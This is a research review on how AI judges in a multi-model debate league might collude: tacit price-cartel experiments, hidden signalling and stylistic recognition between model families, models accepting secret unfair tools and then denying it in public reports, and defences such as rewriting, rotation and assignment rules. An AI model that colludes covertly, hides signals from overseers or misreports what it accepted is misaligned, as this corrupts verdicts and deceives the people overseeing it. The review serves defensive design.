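Models often defaulted to the first option listed. Offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people who had to coordinate mostly chose Florida, while models almost always chose the first option. Extra reasoning did not help, and GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale before choosing the first option anyway. This default is easy to disrupt, because two models that see the list in different orders will choose different options.

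Shared instructions can create a stronger default. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to answer as someone from Amsterdam would, the Qwen models' coordination score for Amsterdam rose from 1.92 to 2.80. Judges on a debate panel normally receive the same instructions, so the wording could make them agree more often without making them more accurate.

In another game, the players had conflicting interests. Two players each have a square on a board and separately assign every disc to one of the squares. The owner of the square earns the disc's value if they agree, and both players lose 20% of that value if they disagree. One obvious rule is to assign each disc to the nearer square. GPT-oss models, matched with choices that students had made earlier, played much like an agent following that rule. The two sides together earned 60.8 points, compared with 51.5 for pairs of students.

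Judges could divide wins by a similar rule, such as favouring A in debates about economics and B in debates about law. But the game penalises players for disagreeing, and a debate panel doesn't need to penalise its judges for that.

### Judges with the same default

Suppose C argues that closing a city centre to cars would cut road deaths by a fifth, and cites a study of a much smaller town. The rules require evidence that applies to the case under debate, and this evidence is borderline. If each judge independently accepts such evidence half the time, all three accept it in one debate out of eight, but if all three give debaters the benefit of the doubt by default, they accept it every time. The judges don't need an agreement, a memory of earlier debates or any idea who is arguing.

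This leniency, like a loose standard learned from feedback, does not depend on anyone being lenient in return, so a more precise rule about evidence might be enough to change the verdicts.

A shared default about whom to favour could instead help mainly one family. Suppose all six families favour the first family on the entry list other than themselves. A favours B, and B, C, D, E and F all favour A. Every judge in A's debates then votes for A, which wins all five, but only A and B favour each other. Forming three separate trading pairs would be harder, because the families would need a default that divides them into pairs. Organisers could prevent the bias towards A by hiding names or giving each judge the list in a different order. Aharon and colleagues did not test judging, so it is unclear whether models would apply such a default when judging on a panel.

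### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing experiments let models respond to each other over many rounds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as sellers of identical products that cost $1 each to supply. The sellers set prices simultaneously each round, and customers tended to buy from the cheaper one. The sellers could not exchange messages. Each normally saw everyone's past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the formula for demand.

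With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47, at which neither can raise its immediate profit by changing its own price alone. Their joint profit is highest at $1.92. A run ended when prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Patient sellers had instructions to maximise profit with a discount factor of 0.95, and impatient sellers had a discount factor of 0. Each result in the table comes from ten runs.

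| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one larger model and one smaller | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

The last three percentages understate how far prices rose, because they compare larger markets with the competitive price for two sellers. With *N* sellers charging the same price *p*, each seller's share of potential customers is

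*s* = *e*^((2 − *p*)/0.25) / (*N* × *e*^((2 − *p*)/0.25) + 1),

and the competitive price solves *p* = 1 + 0.25/(1 − *s*). This gives about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against these prices, the increases were 46%, 23% and 15%.

More sellers still made coordination harder. Four sellers took 542 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two, and five never settled within 1,000 rounds. In the table, the final-round price was lowest with five sellers, but it was still above the competitive level.

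Three sellers charged $2.00, the price that maximises their joint profit. Because $2.00 is also a round number and twice their cost, they may have reached it as a focal point without calculating the cartel price.

None of these experiments paired language models from different developers. The larger and smaller models were the 32-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same DeepSeek model, and a follow-up used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The 21% increase therefore shows that a difference in size did little to prevent high prices within one family. Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learning agent, a simpler program that learns the value of each price by trial and error. Those pairs never settled, and their prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. A debate panel contains no such program, so this result is poor evidence that mixing families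 of language models would prevent collusion.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models in markets of four sellers and found that mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion. Which models were in the market mattered more. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the monopoly rent (the extra profit available from pricing as a monopoly would), four Gemini sellers captured 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers captured 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

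In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Models that tended to raise prices more earned less of it. If judging worked similarly, the most lenient model families would give away more than they received, and stricter families would benefit.

Instructions also affected prices. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 priced above the competitive level in 98.7% of rounds under one prompt and 53.0% under another. Keppo and colleagues found that patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged 57% above the competitive price. When told to avoid collusion, they charged about $1.04, which is well below the competitive price, so the instruction did more than stop collusion.

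### Testing whether anyone punishes a cheat

High prices do not prove that sellers are colluding, because a seller might misread demand, copy a number from its prompt or add a fixed amount to its costs. In a cartel, sellers keep prices high because their rivals would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment by forcing one seller to cheat.

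The researchers made two copies of a running market, including every seller's history and the random numbers that would affect later choices. They forced one seller to cut its price for one round in the first copy and changed nothing in the second. Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to $1.63. If its rival then drops to $1.63 in the first copy but stays at $1.81 in the second, the rival has matched the whole cut.

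Even without a cartel, a seller that maximizes only its current profit would lower its price by 29% to 44% of a rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and the rival's cut is not profitable. As a further check, they multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which should not affect a strategy based on the market but can expose one that depends on particular numbers.

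Tran and Yu then trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. One rival was a copy of the model. Another played tit for tat, copying the model's last price. A third charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10% to 25% in about half the rounds, and stopped undercutting for ten rounds only if the model started a costly price war. After training, they paired the model with a copy of itself. The table shows results from one training run against each rival.

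| Trained against | What it learned | Profit with its copy, relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed amount to its cost | About the same | None |
| Tit for tat | Keep its price high | 1.50 times | None |
| A cheating rival | Match the other seller's cuts | 1.49 times | Matches it fully |

Training against tit for tat taught the model that cutting its own price was a mistake, but not how to punish a rival that cut its price. When it played a copy of itself, both charged twice their cost, and either could have gained by cutting its price by 10%. The model trained against the cheating rival also charged twice its cost when it played a copy of itself, but a 10% cut lost money because the other copy matched it. Someone who saw only prices and profits could not have told the two pairs apart.

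The punishment was also fragile. Copies of the model trained against the cheating rival made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. In the runs where copies kept prices high, cuts of up to 5% were profitable on average, even when the other copy matched them. The model never learned to start the price war that would have stopped its training rival from cheating, because it almost never tried one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the model learned to start them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one.

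Among nine models prompted without training or instructions to punish, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

These results weaken the case that a cartel produced the high prices Keppo and colleagues observed. Their patient sellers often wrote about avoiding price wars, but many of Tran and Yu's models wrote about retaliation and never retaliated. The fall from 22% to 7% when one seller could not see the other's past prices suggests that the sellers were using that information. But Keppo and colleagues did not force a seller to cheat, so it is unknown whether the others would have punished it.

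### Why judging differs from pricing

Sellers in these games see prices and profits in every round, while judges may never learn how anyone else voted. The condition for a trade between A and B, *d* ≥ *c*/*g*, assumes that B always notices when A stops helping. If B notices with probability *q*, it becomes

*d* ≥ *c*/(*c* + *q*(*g* − *c*)).

Keppo and colleagues derive the same condition for sellers that cannot always detect a price cut. With *g* = 0.75 wins and *c* = 0.15, as before, *d* must be at least 0.22 if the organisers publish every vote and B stops helping after any vote against it (*q* = 7/8). If they publish only verdicts and B stops helping only after losing all three debates that A judges (*q* = 1/8), *d* must be at least 0.67. These figures ignore the rare cases in which B loses all three debates despite A's help. If B never learns how A judged, *q* is zero and the trade cannot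 hold for any family that discounts the future.

How a model learns to judge may also depend on the rivals it meets in training. If Tran and Yu's results carry over, a judge trained only with copies of itself would learn a fixed standard. A judge that repeatedly loses another model family's support might learn to withdraw its own support in return, even if its developer only wanted it to win debates. Tran and Yu trained small models to set prices, so this is a guess about larger models and written arguments.

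Organisers could also strengthen a shared default by accident. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two identical sellers share instructions that another model revised after each set of markets. Total profits did not rise significantly over three revisions, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to the monopoly level. The sellers did similarly well in new markets. Competing developers would not normally write joint instructions for their debaters, but organisers do write them for a whole panel of judges. If they keep revising those instructions until the judges agree more often, they may select for a shared leniency unrelated to the quality of the arguments.

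The rewards also differ. In the pricing games, all sellers can profit from higher prices at the expense of customers, who have no prices of their own to raise in response. In the six-family tournament, two families can gain only at the expense of other families, which also judge. The pricing games provide no evidence on how models would choose whom to leave out.

This limit disappears if organisers score each debater separately and advance everyone above a pass mark. All six families could then benefit from lenient scoring, much as sellers benefit from high prices. The leniency could be more stable than a cartel, because a judge that becomes strict does not improve its own score, while a seller that undercuts its rivals gains customers immediately. Lenient scoring could therefore last without the threat of punishment, and a test that detects only punishment would miss it.

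## Hidden signals between models that share no training

Even if the organisers remove the names, a debater could identify itself to a partner on the panel through a hidden signal. Models from different developers would have difficulty agreeing on a signal, but they may not need to, because some models can already recognise text written by another model family.

### How little a signal has to carry

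A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one family out of six takes

log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits.

If A and B are already partners, B needs only a mark that is either present or absent, which carries at most one bit. The mark must also be rare enough that other debaters seldom produce it by accident. Limiting accidental matches to one speech in 1,000 requires a mark of about ten bits, which easily fits in a speech of several hundred words. Shortening speeches would therefore do little to prevent signalling.

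The harder problem is that A must know what the mark means. Copies of one model may interpret a mark the same way because they share training. Models from different families would need an earlier channel to agree on a code, or would have to arrive at the same one independently. The focal-point experiments suggest that independent agreement is harder across families, whose defaults differ more.

### Whether models can form a code

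Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested whether separate instances of a model could communicate a choice between two options through ordinary prose, without agreeing on a code beforehand. Most of the seven models did this easily when they could signal openly. When they had to avoid detection, most did much worse, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 92% of items, compared with 25% by chance.

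In a smaller test with three models from different families, mixed pairs succeeded on 40% to 83% of items. These rates probably overstate how well mixed pairs can signal, because each model had already succeeded on all 30 test items when paired with a copy of itself. Both models in a pair had also been told that they were playing a signalling game. A debate judge has no instruction to look for a signal, so it would first have to infer that one might be present.

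An earlier chance to share a code makes a large difference to how well models from different families can signal to each other. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that pairs of similar models communicated covertly better than mixed pairs when the receiver did not know the sender's code, but that sharing the code narrowed the gap. Organisers who want to prevent signalling between families should therefore pay particular attention to private contact before the debates.

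Successful hidden signalling between models of one family is weak evidence that it would work on a panel of models from different families. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) points out that agents trained together can settle on arbitrary conventions that independently trained agents do not share. It also notes that researchers had tested an earlier measure of hidden signalling only on a model communicating with itself.

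Models could also pick up a preference through training. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. If developers train their models on tournament transcripts, a judge might pick up another family's preferences along with its arguments.

The effect is usually stronger between related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that one model variant's internal representation of a trait helped predict text from another variant with that trait, but not text from models in different families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's output expressed the teacher's preference in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same data did so in only a few percent.

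Other results on transfer between model families conflict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some pairs from different families that split text into similar units. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a skill would pass from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student and found no gain. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Transfer between families is therefore possible but unreliable. None of these experiments tested whether a model can pick up a preference for another family's arguments, and doing so would not by itself give two models a shared code.

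### Accepting a private advantage

Models might not need to invent a channel if someone offers them one. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered players in two four-player games a private message channel or secret strategic hints. A player that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became available only if the partner agreed. There was no penalty for refusing.

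The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then offered the same tools in neutral wording. Access was still private and exclusive, but the offer didn't mention unfairness. They later tested four newer models with both offers. The table shows acceptance rates for the two models that had always refused and the four newer ones.

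| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A model that refuses an offer labelled unfair may therefore accept the same offer without the label. Under neutral wording, the two models that originally refused accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so they did not seem to have a general habit of accepting tools.

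Models accepted the offer less often when it carried a stronger warning. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models in the main experiment accepted at most 16% of the time, although Mixtral and three small models were not all deterred as easily by every version of the warning. Debate organisers could state in their instructions that private coordination is unfair, but anyone offering models a private channel would have no reason to repeat the warning.

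Four small models also played the games with the tools. In one game, players bluff about their cards and can challenge one another's claims. Players challenged 31% of the time with the private channel and 98% without it, and 74% of their private messages contained a pact not to challenge each other. This is close to an explicit agreement on reciprocal leniency.

One unwilling partner can prevent such a deal. GPT-4.1 accepted the channel every time but formed alliances in only 30% of cases, because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. The players had human names, so these choices do not show that GPT-4.1 recognised or preferred Claude.

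The experiment measured whether models would use a private advantage, not whether they could invent a code. It also rewarded players for beating the others, an incentive that a tournament might give debaters but need not give judges. Asking models afterwards would not reliably reveal what they had accepted. When an observer could see only the model's public report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted a collusive tool, and both OpenAI models sometimes denied it.

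### When style identifies the debater

B does not have to send a signal if A can recognise B's style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five models to name the developer behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. The five models saw one text at a time, with no list of candidates. The table shows how often they named the right developer.

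| Model identifying the text | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google texts | Texts from eight other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

Two models can trade favours based on writing style only if each recognises the other. Claude and Gemini models probably could, but a DeepSeek model would often fail to return a favour to the right debater. Similar styles would cause further mistakes. The three strongest models attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, so a judge trying to help Claude might help one of them instead.

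*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested texts closer to debate speeches. Four model families analysed political statements for a system that uses adversarial advocates, and Dietrich removed explicit identities from the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named a text's model family 70% of the time without examples and 99.6% of the time after seeing 40 labelled ones. Llama-3.3-70B performed at about chance without examples and reached only 39% with them.

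Dietrich suggests that Claude may have an advantage in recognising its own writing. But Claude identified 97% of Gemini's texts and 79% of its own, so the gap with Llama could also arise because Claude is better at recognising style in general.

If a league publishes transcripts with the debaters' names after each tournament, it gives future judges labelled examples of every family's style. These examples become less useful as new model versions appear. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a system to distinguish five families. It was right 99.7% of the time on familiar kinds of text from familiar versions, 84% on new versions, and 74% when both the version and the kind of text were new.

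These studies asked a model or classifier to identify the author. They did not test whether a judge would do so unprompted, or whether it would favour an author it recognised. Agent Island's jurors favoured models from their own provider, but this does not show that models use style to find partners in other families.

### What rewriting removes

Organisers could have a separate model rewrite every argument before the judges see it. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how well a simple trained classifier could still tell eight model families apart after changes to their text.

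These results give a rough estimate of how much a trading pair gains from recognising each other's speeches. Suppose A labels each speech in B's debate separately. It recognises B's speech with probability *a* and mistakes the opponent's speech for B's with probability *e*. If the classifier's errors are spread evenly over the other seven families, *e* = (1 − *a*)/7. A votes for the speech it labels as B's if there is exactly one, and otherwise votes honestly.

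More exactly, A backs whichever speech it alone labels as B's, even if that label is wrong. In an evenly matched debate, A then votes for B with probability 1/2 + (*a* − *e*)/2. A guaranteed vote adds 25 percentage points to B's chance of winning, so this imperfect favour adds

25 × (*a* − *e*).

| Change to the text | Families identified correctly | Value of A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 19.7 points |
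| Opening and closing words and formatting removed | 71.9% | 17.0 points |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols removed as well | 67.0% | 15.6 points |
| Full paraphrase | 71.9% | 17.0 points |
| Full paraphrase, then all the removals | 55.9% | 12.4 points |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so even the heaviest rewriting left a good deal of identifying information. It would reduce B's expected gain from A's votes to 0.37 wins, from 0.75 with perfect recognition. With an expected penalty of 0.15 wins, the discount factor needed to sustain the trade would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. Rewriting therefore makes trading less attractive but does not rule it out, and a stronger judge might recognise more than this classifier did.

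Some of what survives rewriting is in the content. Desai and colleagues found that GPT models tend to point out gaps in the evidence, while Claude models often grant an opposing point before answering it. A faithful rewrite has to keep these moves because judges need them to assess the argument. A hidden signal in the choice of content could survive for the same reason.

Desai and colleagues also tested rewriting on texts by people. The share of private peer reviews whose writers were correctly identified fell from about 41% to 15%, but Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on research papers fell only from 35% to 31%. These figures concern individual people, so they do not show how well rewriting would hide a model family, but they suggest that its benefit depends heavily on the kind of text.

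Nobody appears to have measured how rewriting affects the accuracy of a debate panel. A rewrite might drop a qualification that an argument depends on, or repair a weak explanation that should have lost the debater votes. If each judge's chance of picking the better side fell from 70% to 68%, an honest panel of three would be right 75.8% of the time instead of 78.4%.

Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much trading there is. In the earlier example where all six families traded, the panel was right 70% of the time. Even if rewriting ended all trading, the panel would be right less often than that once each judge's accuracy fell below about 64%. Because rewriting only weakens recognition, the loss would have to be smaller still for rewriting to improve verdicts.

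Organisers could start with a standard format, which takes less work than paraphrasing. In Modarres and colleagues' test, removing formatting and the opening and closing words reduced recognition as much as a full paraphrase did, without rewording the rest. Organisers would have to check that the removed words contained no part of the argument, but they would not need another model to interpret it.

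## Rotation and assignment rules: theory and the record of human panels

Organisers may not be able to hide who is arguing, but they decide who judges whom. They can make two model families meet less often, stop them from ever judging each other, or keep a family's votes from affecting its own chances.

### Making favours wait

A favour is worth less to the family that gives it if the return comes later. Suppose A and B are able to exchange favours in any given tournament with probability *q*. After one exchange, the next comes *t* tournaments later with probability *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ⁻¹, and anything gained then has weight *d*ᵗ. The average weight of the next exchange is

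*dq* + *d*²*q*(1 − *q*) + *d*³*q*(1 − *q*)² + … = *dq*/(1 − *d* + *dq*).

This replaces *d* in the condition *d* ≥ *c*/*g*. The table shows its value for two patient families with *d* = 0.95.

| Chance of an exchange in each tournament | Average wait (tournaments) | Effective discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.28 |

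Cutting *q* from 1 to 0.1 stops a trade of favours if the giver loses 70% of what the receiver gains. If the giver loses only 30%, *q* must fall below about 0.023, or one tournament in 44. Rotation therefore works much better alongside penalties.

A fixed schedule does slightly better than a random one. If A and B meet in exactly every tenth tournament, the factor is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. With a random draw it is 0.66, because partners sometimes meet again soon.

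The six-family tournament leaves almost no room for rotation, because organisers can leave only one eligible family off each panel. They can keep A and B from judging each other throughout a tournament, but not C and D as well, because B's debate with C would then have only two eligible judges. If they separate a different pair each tournament, every pair can still trade in 14 of every 15 tournaments, and the effective discount factor stays at about 0.95.

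Organisers could instead keep a longer list of families and draw six for each tournament. If the list held the 11 developers whose texts Desai and colleagues studied, A and B would both take part with probability 6/11 × 5/10 = 27%, which gives a factor of 0.84. The list would need at least 18 families to bring that probability below 10%. Inviting every family to one large tournament would not help, because A would still expect to judge B three times.

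The formula also assumes that only the family that received a favour can return it. But a model that has learned to favour any model with a record of leniency can start colluding again with its next partner. In Cahyono's experiments, collusion often formed again with a new partner while the reward continued, so separating two families may not end it.

### Banning mutual judging

Under a stricter rule, if A ever judges B, B never judges A, so the two cannot repay each other directly. The ban has to be permanent, because if A judged B in one tournament and B judged A in the next, each could return the other's favour one tournament later, and the condition for a trade would be the same as before.

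A permanent ban needs far more than six families. Suppose every debate must have at least *k* eligible judges.

1. Take any family X and the group of families that may judge it. When X debates a member of this group, Y, all *k* judges must be allowed to judge X, so they belong to the group too. Every member of the group therefore needs at least *k* judges from inside it.
2. If the group has *m* members, that takes at least *mk* permissions to judge. The group contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and the ban allows one permission per pair. So *m*(*m* − 1)/2 ≥ *mk*, which gives *m* ≥ 2*k* + 1.
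3. Every one of the *n* families in the league needs a group this large, which takes at least *n*(2*k* + 1) permissions in total. The league has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ≥ *n*(2*k* + 1), which gives *n* ≥ 4*k* + 3.

One judge per debate needs at least seven families, and three judges need at least 15. Seven families can manage it with this arrangement:

| Debater | Families that may judge it |
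|---|---|
| A | B, C, E |
| B | C, D, F |
| C | D, E, G |
| D | E, F, A |
| E | F, G, B |
| F | G, A, C |
| G | A, B, D |

Any two rows have exactly one family in common. A and B share C, for example, so C judges their debate. But in the earlier example, a single judge is right only 70% of the time, which is no better than a panel of three when all six families trade. With seven families, the ban therefore lowers accuracy as much as the trading it prevents.

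For three judges, the bound of 15 is also attainable, using a doubly regular tournament. In graph theory, a tournament is a set in which a one-way link joins each pair of members. According to *Hadamard Hypercubes* (2026), each of the *n* members of a doubly regular tournament has links to (*n* − 1)/2 others, and any two members share (*n* − 3)/4 of them. If each link runs from a family to one of its judges, 15 families have seven judges each, and any two families share three.

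Nozaki and Suda (2012) recall in *A characterization of skew Hadamard matrices and doubly regular tournaments* that these arrangements exist exactly when there is a skew Hadamard matrix, a certain grid of 1s and −1s, with one more row and column than there are families. For 15 families, the grid must be 16 by 16. Mathematicians know such grids for every multiple of four below 276 (Falgas-Ravry, Pikhurko and colleagues, 2021, *The codegree threshold of $K_4^-$*), so organisers with enough families could also have larger panels.

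In the 15-family design, each debate has exactly three eligible families for its three seats, so everyone can work out the panel in advance. Each judge also has more power over the families it judges. B's seven judges share the 42 seats in its 14 debates, so each sits in six of B's debates instead of the three expected under a random draw. One loyal judge would bring B 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 extra wins.

Families can also trade favours in a ring. If A judges B, B judges C and C judges A, each can help the next without any two judging each other. In the 15-family design, every permission to judge belongs to four such rings. If A may judge B, for example, A has seven judges and shares three of them with B. The other four may not judge B, so B may judge them, and each completes a ring. There are 105 permissions and each ring uses three, so the design contains 105 × 4/3 = 140 rings, the most that any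 set of one-way permissions among 15 families can produce.

A ring is harder to sustain if each family notices only how its own judge treats it. Suppose C stops helping A. A then stops helping B in the next tournament, and B stops helping C in the one after. C enjoys one more tournament of free help than it would in a two-family trade, and the condition becomes

*d*² ≥ *c*/*g*.

With *c*/*g* = 0.2, the families need a discount factor of at least 0.45 instead of 0.20. Publishing every vote would undo this protection, because B could see C's defection immediately and respond in the next tournament.

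A league that judges itself always contains at least one ring. A path that runs from any family to one of its judges, then to one of that family's judges, and so on, must eventually revisit a family, because every family has a judge and the number of families is finite.

This problem is easier for conferences because they have many reviewers, each of whom reviews only a few papers. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to assign papers so that no ring of authors reviews one another's work. Finding such an assignment is computationally hard in general, even when the only aim is to stop authors from reviewing their own or each other's papers. But in some realistic settings an assignment without short rings always exists, and the paper's approximate method for finding one works very well in practice.

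### Splitting the entrants into two groups

Research on impartial selection looks for rules that remove a judge's temptation to vote against its close rivals. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) considers a group whose members vote on which of them to select, where each member cares only about being selected. In the paper, a rule is strategyproof if no member can change its own chances by changing its votes.

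A simple strategyproof rule splits the members into two groups, ignores votes within each group, and selects from each group the members with the most votes from the other. With six model families, A, B and C debate one another before a panel of D, E and F, then judge the debates between D, E and F. The best debater in each group advances. A's votes affect only which of D, E and F advances, so A gains nothing by voting against a strong opponent.

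A and D can still trade votes under the split. D has two debates and wins each with probability 3/4 if A's vote is guaranteed. It has a 9/16 chance of winning both, and a 1/16 chance of winning only one and then coming first by lot in a three-way tie. A's help raises D's chance of advancing from 33.3% to 62.5%, and D can do the same for A.

At least until the final, A and D give up less in this trade than they would in the full tournament. They compete for different places, so A can help D without lowering its own chance of advancing.

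Drawing new groups for each tournament puts A and D on opposite sides with probability 3/5. Under the rotation formula, this lowers a discount factor of 0.95 only to 0.92. It also reduces accuracy, because the two best debaters fall into the same group with probability 2/5 and only one of them can advance. Alon and colleagues prove that a random split into two groups still selects members with, on average, at least a quarter of the greatest possible support. This guaranteed fraction rises as more members are selected.

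They also prove that such selection rules can offer almost no protection against pairs who coordinate their votes. Suppose a rule selects one of six members, and no two members can ever both gain by changing their votes together.

1. If nobody votes for anyone, at least two members each have at most a 1/5 chance of selection. Call them A and B.
2. Now let A and B vote for each other. Because they cannot both gain, one of them, say A, still has at most a 1/5 chance.
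3. Let A withdraw its vote for B. A's own vote cannot affect its chances, so they remain at most 1/5, although A is now the only member with any support.

The rule can therefore guarantee an obvious winner at most a 20% chance, compared with 16.7% in a random draw. This rules out a defence against trading pairs based on voting alone. Penalties and outside judges remain options, because the proof assumes that the organisers have neither.

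### Collusion in conference reviewing

Computer-science conferences already use recusal, and reviewers have found ways around it. In 2021, Michael Littman described one collusion ring in Communications of the ACM. The large conferences he discussed have about 5,000 reviewers and accept 15% to 25% of papers, and one conference received 10,000 submissions in a year. These conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, who must declare conflicts of interest and then bid for the papers they want to review.

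Members of the ring told each other the titles of their papers, which defeated the anonymity. They hid their conflicts of interest, bid for each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts, and wrote very positive reviews. Some privately lobbied the senior reviewers, and members occasionally threatened honest reviewers.

A few dishonest reviews can matter a great deal because honest reviewers often disagree. In a 2014 experiment that Littman recalls, two committees independently reviewed the same submissions, and one rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. Many papers were evidently close enough to the acceptance threshold for one vote to decide them. Littman's account is good evidence that people trade reviews despite a recusal rule, but he describes a single case and doesn't name the conference, so we can't infer much from it about how common such rings are.

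Bidding gave the ring a way to choose whom it judged. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed limiting that choice with a lottery. Organisers set a maximum probability for each reviewer-paper pair. Within those limits, a program finds the probabilities that give the best expected match between reviewers' expertise and papers, then draws an assignment at random using those probabilities.

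The researchers tested the method on reconstructed data from a 2018 conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, assigning three reviewers to each paper. Capping the chance of every reviewer-paper pairing at 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible match quality. They also simulated one dishonest reviewer who bid for a single target paper. Under the usual assignment method, the reviewer with the eighth-best match never got the paper without bidding for it and always got it by bidding dishonestly. Even the reviewer with the hundredth-best match got it more than a quarter of the time by bidding dishonestly. With the lottery, no reviewer's chance exceeded 50%.

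Jecmen and colleagues also prevented associates from reviewing the same paper. When they randomly divided the reviewers into groups of 15 to represent institutions, adding this rule did not reduce match quality. A debate organiser could use a similar rule to avoid putting two models from the same family on one panel.

The lottery protects a debate league less than a conference, because a conference reviewer may need one particular paper, while a family can repay its partner in any of several debates. The six-family tournament fills three seats from four eligible families, so their chances of selection average 75% and cannot all be capped at 50%. With eight families, six would be eligible for the three seats, and a 50% cap would be possible. But A would still have six chances to judge B, and the probability of doing so at least once would be 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%.

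Jecmen and colleagues could not measure how much their method would reduce dishonesty at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers were cheating. They also state that the method does not address reviewers who trade favourable reviews after being randomly assigned each other's papers, which is the situation of two model families in a debate league.

### Vote trading between sports judges

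At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French figure-skating judge said that her federation had pressed her to support a Russian pair in return for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing. She later withdrew the statement. The alleged deal traded votes across two competitions, much like E and F exchanging votes in separate debates.

Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, looked for such trading by comparing the marks that the same skaters received with and without a judge from their own country:

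mark = *b* × (1 if a compatriot is on the panel, otherwise 0) + skater's usual level + leniency of the round + error

Here *b* measures how much a compatriot's presence raises the panel's average mark. It includes the compatriot's own favouritism and any change in the other judges' marks.

The data from before the reforms cover 2,976 performances at 16 events. The compatriot's own marks accounted for only 25% to 30% of the total effect of having a compatriot on the panel. The other judges supplied the rest. Each raised their marks by about a third as much as the compatriot did, but an average panel had more than seven of them. Trading can explain this, since a Russian judge on the panel can return a German judge's favour, and so can informal influence between judges who work together. Simple national favouritism cannot explain it. Nor can a shared taste for a national style, because a German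 judge's taste in Russian skating should not depend on whether a Russian is also on the panel.

The skaters do not seem to have performed better in front of a compatriot judge. Under a later scoring system, the subjective marks rose when a compatriot was judging, but the marks for a programme's difficulty, which followed a formula, did not.

After the scandal, the International Skating Union stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark, hoping that judges could then break a deal without their partners finding out. Zitzewitz found that the total effect instead rose by about 20%, although the increase was not statistically significant. Panels had also grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted each judge's influence.

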